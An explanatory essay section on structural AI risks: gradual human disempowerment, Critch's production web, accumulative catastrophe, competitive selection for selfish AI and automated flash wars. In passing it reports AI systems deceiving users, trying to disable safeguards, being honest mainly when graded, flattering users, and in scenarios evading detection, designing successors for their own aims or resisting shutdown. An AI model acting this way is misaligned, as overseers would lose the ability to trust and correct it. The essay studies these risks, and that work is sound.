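AI could end this arrangement because people may have no other work to move to. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to tasks that machines could not do, but AI may learn those as well. A company that insisted on human managers would then lose to rivals that let AI make faster decisions. AI workers are also easy to copy and never tire, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or make social security contributions. Automation also speeds up when people expect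 it, because companies and students stop investing in skills that a machine may soon have.

The institutions would keep running, but would no longer need to look after people to do so. Where institutions already reward harm, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively, as in Christiano's examples.

### A tenfold economy with lower wages

In a made-up example, an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them to workers. AI then raises output tenfold while labor's share falls to 2%, so workers earn 20 units in total, two thirds less than before. The table adds a flat 30% tax on all income.

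| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labor's share | 60% | 2% |
| Total wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income of capital owners | 40 | 980 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital income | 12 | 294 |

Wages might be a poor warning sign because they can rise even as labor's share of output falls. With output at 1,000, they stay above the original 60 as long as labor's share is above 6%. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

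In this example, government revenue rises from 30 to 300, so the government could bring workers' income back to 60 by giving them 40, about 4% of what capital owners receive. But workers have little bargaining power left. Their share of tax revenue falls from 60% to 2%, so the government could lose all their taxes with little effect. In a competitive economy, labor's share of income also roughly measures how much output depends on labor. If one worker in ten went on strike, output would fall by about 6% before the change and about 0.2% after it. Companies also have less reason to make what workers want, because wages can buy only 2% of the economy's output, down from 60%.

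Workers would still have their votes, but votes alone might not restrain a government that no longer needs their money or labor. The result also depends on who owns the capital. If every household held an equal share, everyone would be about ten times as rich, and the fall in wages would matter much less.

### Governments that do not need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on AI instead of its citizens' work to a rentier state, a country that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its people. Citizens of rentier states take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. By contrast, governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway stayed a democracy after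 becoming rich from oil, but it was already a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work.

Rulers have also depended on people to enforce their orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats them risks a coup. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove much of this restraint. They would also let a government detect and stop a revolt before it became dangerous.

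Voters might still elect politicians, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. The laws might become too complex for anyone to follow without AI help. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a government could look excellent for years, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services.

### Ideas that do not need believers

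Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas, customs and works of art competing to be copied. Harmful ideas have often spread, but only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas would weaken that limit. They could also try out new variants of harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them. Society took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media.

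An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Users could then bring out similar behavior in other companies' models with a few lines of instructions. The pattern spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

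People could lose influence over culture as a whole even if human culture does not decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries they live in.

### How one loss leads to another

These institutions can check one another, as when voters use the state to repair the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have a similar reason to lobby for it and to make it look attractive.

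Fixing one problem can also create another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, that would prevent poverty, but people would now depend on the government just when it had stopped depending on them. If it regulated AI-made culture to protect voters from manipulation, it would gain power over what they see. Giving voters more direct power over the government would make it more vulnerable to whatever beliefs they had picked up from AI-made culture.

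Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People remain comfortable or become richer, but AI activity takes up nearly all of the economy and nobody can redirect it. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs. AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making goods that only people want. Entertainment and pleasant drugs might be cheap even when food is not. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which do not understand or influence the systems that feed them.

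### How it differs from unemployment, inequality and takeover

Mass unemployment could occur without disempowerment if everybody lived on dividends from AI companies and could still replace the government and redirect the economy. People could also lose their influence while keeping their jobs, for instance if their work consisted of approving AI decisions that they could not judge.

Ordinary inequality shifts money and power from some people to others, but the rich still need employees, customers and guards. Gradual disempowerment could eventually take power from the rich too, if they no longer understood what their companies were doing. It also differs from a deliberate seizure of power by a few people, because everyone involved may only be trying to keep up with competitors.

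People could also lose control without an AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a farmer who goes hungry after a great harvest because he can't cook lacks control over feeding himself. A society could lose control if its members could no longer agree on a goal, received information too late, or lacked the means to deal with problems as they arose.

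A region's food supply might depend on many companies' AI trading systems. If their interactions left its shops empty, and no one could work out why or restore deliveries, the region would have lost control of its food supply, although no system had decided that it should go hungry. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also treats control as a matter of degree, so the region might still run its schools well, and a neighboring region might have plenty to eat.

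### What the American job market shows

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but the AI investment boom was adding work in factories and construction. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that October had 1.09 job openings per unemployed person, although young Americans had great difficulty finding work.

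The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. In the US, it fell from 4.5% to 4% in the year to November 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labor force shrank by about 1.04 million people over that year, to 170.5 million. Those figures imply that the number of people with work fell slightly, from about 163.8 million to about 163.7 million. By this measure, the rate fell because the workforce shrank, not because more people found jobs. A separate survey of employers shows modest job growth over the same period.

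Economists mainly attribute the smaller workforce to retirements and tighter immigration. The number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job also fell by 547,000 in November, which gives no sign that AI was discouraging people from looking for work. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in the demand for workers, but a slow decline could easily go undetected.

There is some evidence of a slow decline in office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US. They estimate that there are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million there would be if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers say the gap is mostly due to companies hiring fewer people, not layoffs.

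The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their data on job advertisements are better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Interest rates affect every industry, so they do not easily explain that difference, but the industries that adopted AI may also have overhired during the pandemic.

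The pattern closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is output growing while jobs decline. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services produce over 40% of American output and are still growing, but they have been losing jobs since late 2022. Farms and factories also produced more with fewer people for long periods, and their workers found other jobs. That may be happening again, because the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023. Kulveit and colleagues predict that workers will eventually have no other jobs to move to, and present data cannot show whether that will happen.

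IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) reports a World Economic Forum survey in which employers expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million by 2032. They also expect 14 in every 100 workers to need training and not get it, up from 11 in 2025. The increase could be an early sign that companies are investing less in people's skills, or it could mean only that the need for training is growing faster than budgets.

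These figures all count jobs rather than influence. Kulveit and colleagues want statistics agencies to track the share of output that goes to AI, separately from labor and capital. They also propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and using the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

### Handing judgment to a chatbot

Influence is easier to study in single conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using an automated tool that protects users' privacy. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic.

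On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. People who rely on satellite navigation may lose the skill of navigating by the stars, but that does not count as disempowerment. Suppose someone wants to save a forest from a building project but has no time to write to the council. If an AI drafts the letter and misstates their view, sending it does not express their values, even though they understand the facts and know what they want.

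The most common severe problem was the risk that a conversation would distort a user's view of reality, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked what to write to a romantic partner, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, apparently sent them nearly word for word, and came back for more. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

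A rare problem can still affect many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 of those conversations involved a severe problem, there would be 400,000 such conversations every week.

Among chats that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies often train models on such ratings, so they may be rewarding the behavior that creates the risk. Even a scoring model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the riskier response a higher score.

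Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This may be because different kinds of users started leaving ratings, or because users came to trust AI more. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any particular model. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

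None of this shows that people are losing influence over institutions, since someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters can still vote and strike. Sharma and colleagues suggest that handing over judgment could lead to a loss of influence through work. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If people in the winning teams have handed their judgment over to AI, important work could drift away from human values while humans remain officially in charge.

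### Would owners and leaders stay in charge?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of this for ordinary people but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the humans who own the capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among copies would push wages down toward the cost of the computers they run on, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax the systems' income heavily. In the example above, the 980 units would still belong to people, though perhaps to very few.

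Davidson also asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies could lose power if their AI was aligned. Truthful advisers would warn these leaders, who are few and deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. He guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Because the process would be slow, he thinks people could wait until they understood it better and then use powerful AI to respond. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is wiser and better motivated than people.

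Kulveit replied that the person formally in charge of an institution is often closer to its servant. Britain still collects customs duties in the king's name, as it did in the thirteenth century, but the king no longer has a real say in them. If a government's AI served the government as an institution, its leaders would approve whatever the AI proposed. If it served one leader personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and others would fight that. Another reader objected to the royal example because kings lost power through rebellions, and Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded. The example shows that an office can survive long after it has lost its power, but it is poor evidence that the power is lost peacefully.

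Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, with no limits on what it did. Each such deal would put pressure on competitors to accept one too. Davidson answered that a ruler with aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented the ruler's interests. The author replied that safe AI may perform so much worse than unsafe AI that people would not choose it, even if they knew how to build it.

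Good advice also helps only leaders who listen to it, and leaders often choose bad human advisers. Davidson himself described how truthful AI might disappear from the market. Customers would prefer systems that flattered them and their political side, and companies would drop models whose warnings made them look bad. Eventually even the companies' staff might not have a truthful system to consult. He found this more convincing than he had expected, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied partly support it. But he noted that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this honesty might spread to other subjects. The tests on OpenAI's o3 give a reason to doubt that it would spread, because the late version of the model kept its promises mainly when it believed its grader rewarded honesty.

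### Property and votes as a last defense

People without jobs might still be safe if the law protected their savings and pensions, but they would depend on the government continuing to enforce property rights and pay benefits. One reply to Davidson pointed out that wages are a form of insurance. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas someone living on a pension may starve if it stops.

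In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), Richard Ngo distinguishes economic efficiency, which economists judge under normal conditions, from political power, which depends on what would happen in the worst case. He measures people's autonomy by whether they could survive and pursue their plans even if others turned against them. By that standard, people on a generous basic income could be far richer than today's workers and much less autonomous. Ngo regards strong property rights as one of the best lines for citizens to defend against a growing state. He does not discuss gradual disempowerment by name.

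That line protects people who own something. People who own nothing would need the government to tax those who do, and Ngo warns that new recurring taxes on property weaken ownership. The two defenses could therefore conflict unless most households acquired capital while their work was still valuable. Davidson similarly suggests that the government tax AI, give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new government decision each year.

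*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful about liberal institutions. It argues that ideas from economics, law and political science tend to make bad futures look less likely, but that liberal institutions may need radical changes to include AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power even if each AI is aligned with its user, and he doubts that humans would survive this for long.

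### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. In their account, people mostly watch as institutions drift away from them, although people have often organized against changes of this size.

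English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and other protesters have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt AI training data. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI companies, and people who lost their jobs or freedom to AI.

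Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger worker protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls China's economy more tightly, so the technology would spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles. People might also react before the technology arrives. Just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, people who expect AI to make them powerless might organize early enough to change what companies build. Jedlička calls such a break in society's course a "social singularity".

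This is a strong objection to the claim that people would gradually lose power without resisting. It is a weaker reason to expect their resistance to succeed, since Jedlička accepts that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. He also grants that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

People can resist disempowerment most effectively while employers still need their labor and governments still need them as soldiers. But if wages rose during the early stages of automation, as they do in the simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, many people would have little reason to revolt until they had already lost their bargaining power. The Luddites, by contrast, rebelled when machines threatened their living, in a country that still needed millions of workers.

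### Keeping people needed

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. They propose requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI income to support people and subsidize human work. They expect such limits to delay disempowerment at best, because each one reduces profits, and the larger the reduction, the stronger the temptation to get around the limit. Countries that kept people in charge might also fall behind those that did not.

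Other proposals aim to make people better at using the influence they have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. A delegate could keep up with fast negotiations, but people would need to be able to tell whether it was representing them well.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. According to Irwin and Brown, he would use gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. But the government would pay many of the wages. Care workers on strike would still have some leverage, because families would miss them at once, but only as long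 as those families preferred a person to a machine.

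## Collapse with no single cause

Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to keep running after people have lost influence over them. A society that depends on AI could also break down without any person intending it or any machine planning it. In that case, repairing or switching off any one system would not prevent the collapse.

Some industrial accidents have no single cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Several minor failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, even though each part seems to work as intended. In a global supply chain with no slack, a small disruption could spread until the whole chain failed.

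### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this kind of thinking to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist and none dominates.

Critch's main story begins with software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Critch calls this self-sufficient network the production web.

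At first people are delighted, because goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Lawsuits fail because antitrust policy focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers seem to be doing very well. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. Industry gradually uses up the farmland, the drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

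Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries give way. The ending is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people take the lead, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay behind.

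Competitive pressure to produce drives the production web. One remedy is to give every company's AI a strong preference for human survival, and another is to reduce the pressure. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, and that AI researchers neglect the second.

He also wrote a version that takes less than two years. Automated trading organizations give away houses, and they give some homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. The organizations then build factories that each take about six hours to assemble and produce five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

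A later reviewer of the post, who has every researcher they mentor study it, found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Critch assumes that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method, but big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. This objection is a serious problem for the fast version but matters less for the slow one, where competition has years to take effect.

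### If each company's AI served its owners

Christiano concluded that the AI systems in Critch's story must be badly misaligned. He argued that shareholders want to survive as well as to enjoy what production can buy. An AI chief executive that truly served them could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as its rivals, then spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity. It would also tell the board where things were heading.

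Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage with fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes it harder to do so. The AI follows its instructions throughout. Critch adds that a number very close to 1 can't be treated as 1 when many steps depend on it. If each decision kept 99.99% of what mattered to the owners, 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions.

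That calculation assumes that the errors all point the same way and that nobody corrects them. Christiano also rejected Critch's description of the system. To him, an AI that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment. Another participant noted that companies already aim at share value, which can differ from the good of shareholders, since someone may profit from shares in a company that poisons their town.

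The two also disagreed about how much a company loses by caring about people. Critch thought that organizations with no purpose except getting more resources would outcompete those that also valued, say, good relationships between parents and children. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income and one owner reinvests 95%, that owner's share falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by about a third. The table applies that rule to other rates.

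| Fraction of income reinvested | Growth while a 99% reinvestor grows 10,000-fold | Size relative to the 99% reinvestor |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano's argument is therefore sound if keeping people alive and comfortable takes a few percent of income, which is plausible for a very rich economy. It would fail if people kept consuming at today's rate, since the world saves only about a quarter of its income. But even the owner in the last row ends up ten times as rich. Falling behind harms people only if a richer party can take what those people need, through war or weak property rights. Christiano suggested studying treaties to prevent this.

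Another reason Critch expected the ruthless companies to win was that groups whose members share the same goals may cooperate better than groups with mixed values. The production-minded parts of rival countries might therefore help each other overwhelm the rest. Christiano asked for an example and argued that an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese widget makers would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate it. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. That gives them a reason to trade, but it does not explain why they would sacrifice profits for production in general.

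One reader thought the disagreement was about how much effort the meetings between the AI and its board would take. If a small team could bring the AI back into line in a couple of days, companies would be skipping an easy precaution because of competition, and rules that gave everyone time for it might be enough. If the correction took a large part of the effort of the original training, the main problem would be technical. Christiano's own scenario from the following week, *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* (2021), describes a similar boom in automated factories, but in it alignment is somewhat harder, and society handles AI more competently, than he expects.

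Shulman thought Critch's story would need an extreme failure of alignment in governments as well as companies. The United States, its allies and China produce much of the world's output, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would, without intending to, gradually give up control until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

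Christiano's argument about companies is stronger than Critch's. Critch's story works only if shareholders, boards and governments keep accepting a bad bargain long after advisers could have explained it to them. Critch's idea of a process that no participant controls is more convincing when the rivals have no government above them, as with states.

### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the Carnegie Mellon University philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts the decisive and accumulative risk hypotheses. Decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or permanent decline. Accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

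Atoosa Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a 2040 scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", named for its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, personalized propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories design pathogens with AI. Citizens censor themselves because someone may be watching. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of all wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

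Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. The public no longer trusts the news, so governments struggle to organize a response. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack caused the blackout, but a healthier society would have restored power and recovered.

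Suppose, as an invented example, that a blackout becomes a catastrophe only if five safeguards all fail: emergency supplies, stable markets, trusted information, cooperation between countries and military restraint. If each fails independently 10% of the time, all five fail once in 100,000 blackouts. If years of small harms raise each figure to 50%, all five fail about once in 32. Each weakening alone would make catastrophe only five times as likely, but together they make it more than 3,000 times as likely. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the failures also cause one another, so the danger would be greater than in this calculation.

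Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread across the world, but economies recovered, and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines, so it is poor evidence that the world could not recover. Jedlička also faults her account for including only feedback that makes things worse. Her hypothesis depends heavily on the collapse being unrecoverable, but her scenario offers little support for this except the number of things that go wrong at once.

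Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system as a whole. She wants bodies in different sectors to share data and watch for thresholds, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. Nobody has yet measured those thresholds, and she proposes computer simulations as a next step. Even without those measurements, she argues, protecting elections or power grids would help against both AI's present harms and extinction, though people who work on one often see the other as a rival concern.

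### When any one failure is enough

*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a January 2025 essay by a member of Apollo Research, describes a shorter and more frantic crisis. Its writer had previously expected something like Christiano's *What failure looks like*, but came to think the most likely catastrophe would be messier. The essay describes the writer's median catastrophe, not the outcome they think most likely overall.

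By about 2027 in this scenario, AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company, and within a few years it can do nearly all economically valuable work. Developers can align these systems well enough to make them extremely useful, but they don't know how to align a superintelligence. The systems sometimes deceive their users or try to disable safeguards. Developers catch most of these attempts, and everyone keeps using the systems because they are so good at coding. At least three companies are within six months of one another. The step to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. People still make important decisions during that time, but events move too fast for them to decide well.

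Several dangers then become serious at about the same time:

- Countries go to war because a rival has gained an advantage in AI, or soon will.
- A government or criminal group uses AI to cause mass harm, for instance with a new pandemic.
- One company becomes too powerful for any government to control, and seizes power.
- One country does the same to the rest of the world.
- A misaligned AI takes over.

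Everyone involved understands the stakes and has an excuse. Companies blame their competitors, governments blame foreign powers, and people who wanted to stop say the military would not have let them. The writer compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

Most of these dangers would have an obvious culprit once they happened. The catastrophe has no single cause in a different sense from Kasirzadeh's, because preventing one danger leaves all the others. If each of the five had an independent 10% chance of happening during the crisis, the chance of at least one would be about 41%. Removing one would lower this only to 34%, but halving the chance of each would lower it to 23%. In the safeguards example, by contrast, restoring one of the five to full strength would make the catastrophe five times less likely. Repairing whatever safeguards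 it can therefore helps a society a lot against slow damage, but during a race it gains most from slowing down, since haste makes all five dangers worse.

The writer finds the scenario unsatisfying because it doesn't show where to focus efforts. It is also hard to disprove, since almost any disaster during rapid AI progress would fit it. Its more testable claim is that several companies will stay close in capability. If one pulled far ahead, it could pause for safety without being overtaken, but it could also seize power more easily.

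### Does competition select for selfish AI?

All three scenarios rely on competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the American research organization Center for AI Safety, argues that competition would also change what AI systems are like. He says natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behavior, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

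Hendrycks calls behavior "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again. They don't do it to spread their genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. In his commercial parallel, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, and less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. AI given the second instruction has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy the instruction.

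The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated the three conditions that natural selection needs: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets this minimal definition but doubt that much follows from it.

| Condition | How AI products meet it | How they differ from wild animals |
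|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies build and adapt many different systems | Engineers choose many of the changes, often in large leaps |
| Retention | Developers reuse code, data and designs | Ideas also pass between competitors, so family lines blur |
| Differential fitness | Customers and companies copy what works | People decide what counts as working, and can withdraw a product |

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, which breeders select, sometimes ruthlessly, for obedience and docility. A competitive market need not reward aggression either, since buyers don't want products that harm them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, calls an AI selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it doesn't know what a human is. A combine harvester is selfish by that standard, but it doesn't resist being switched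 off. Showing that AI will be selfish in this broad sense therefore doesn't show that it will fight for control.

The comparison with breeding has a weakness, because breeders can only select for what they can see. Hendrycks points out that a product also spreads if it merely appears useful. Suppose 1% of the AI systems in an industry quietly bend the rules, and companies copy those systems 5% more often than the others at each update. After 100 updates they make up 57% of all systems, and after 200 more than 99%. If inspectors found and withdrew one in 20 of them at every update, their advantage would disappear. The outcome depends less on whether selection occurs than on whether anybody can recognize the systems that bend the rules. The honesty tests on OpenAI's o3 suggest recognizing them can be difficult.

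Foresight also protects people only if the designers are on their side. Boudry and Friederich note that AI systems may one day do the designing, and that the process would still be directed rather than blind. But an AI with its own aims could design its successors to serve them, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If superintelligent systems "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive, selection would favor those that resist shutdown, and this could gravely endanger human societies. Boudry finds this argument better founded than the one from instrumental goals. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, while the other argument depends on contested assumptions about cognition and motivation. The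 selection argument therefore applies most to systems that have already escaped, and less to products that companies can still inspect, retrain and recall.

### Rival states with obedient AI

An arms race could end in catastrophe without misaligned AI, because every system in it might follow orders. In a story that Critch calls a flash war, two countries each use AI to monitor the other's weapons and deter attack. Each system is set to answer an attack by annihilating the enemy. One of them malfunctions and reports an attack that is not happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. Requiring officers to approve the launch makes little difference, since they have instructions to act on the system's reports.

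Better sensors would make this accident less likely but would not remove the distrust that led both countries to build such systems. Suppose that each year, each automatic system has a 1% chance of mistakenly starting a war that would devastate both countries, and a country without a system faces an extra 2% chance of attack if its rival has one. The table shows each country's yearly chance of devastation.

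| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | A 0%, B 0% | A 3%, B 1% |
| A automates | A 1%, B 3% | A 2%, B 2% |

If A expects B to automate, A is safer automating too, with a 2% yearly risk of devastation instead of 3%. If A expects B to hold back, A is safer holding back. Mutual automation and mutual restraint are both stable, but mutual automation has a 64% chance of ending in devastation within 50 years. A perfectly loyal adviser on each side would honestly recommend automating if it expected the other side to automate.

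On these figures, loyal AI could also help the countries escape. Neither gains by cheating on an agreement it trusts, so they mainly need a way to inspect each other's systems. Shulman took a similar view. He thought AI advisers able to run a war would also forecast its dangers and warn their leaders, who have so far avoided nuclear war with each other. He accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

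This outcome is harder to avoid if automation also brings an advantage that leaders value more than avoiding a small risk of disaster, such as the power to coerce a rival. Each country would then automate regardless of what the other did, so a treaty would need enforcement as well as inspection.

Another participant in the debate described how the war could happen even if each AI sincerely tried to serve its country. Leaders see that their systems are excellent at most tasks and assume they are just as good at military bargaining. The systems also overestimate their bargaining ability and recommend threats that they expect never to carry out. Once war begins, it moves so fast that leaders fear they would lose if they took back control. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand such power to systems that forecast so badly. His objection is strong if the systems are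 superintelligent, but armies could install automatic retaliation long before superintelligence exists.

Critch wanted more specialists to research how AI systems and their owners can bargain with one another, but Shulman expected capable, loyal AI to do much of that work itself. He thought the agreements people have to reach earlier, while they are still developing the systems, were more important.

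## Permanent rule by a few

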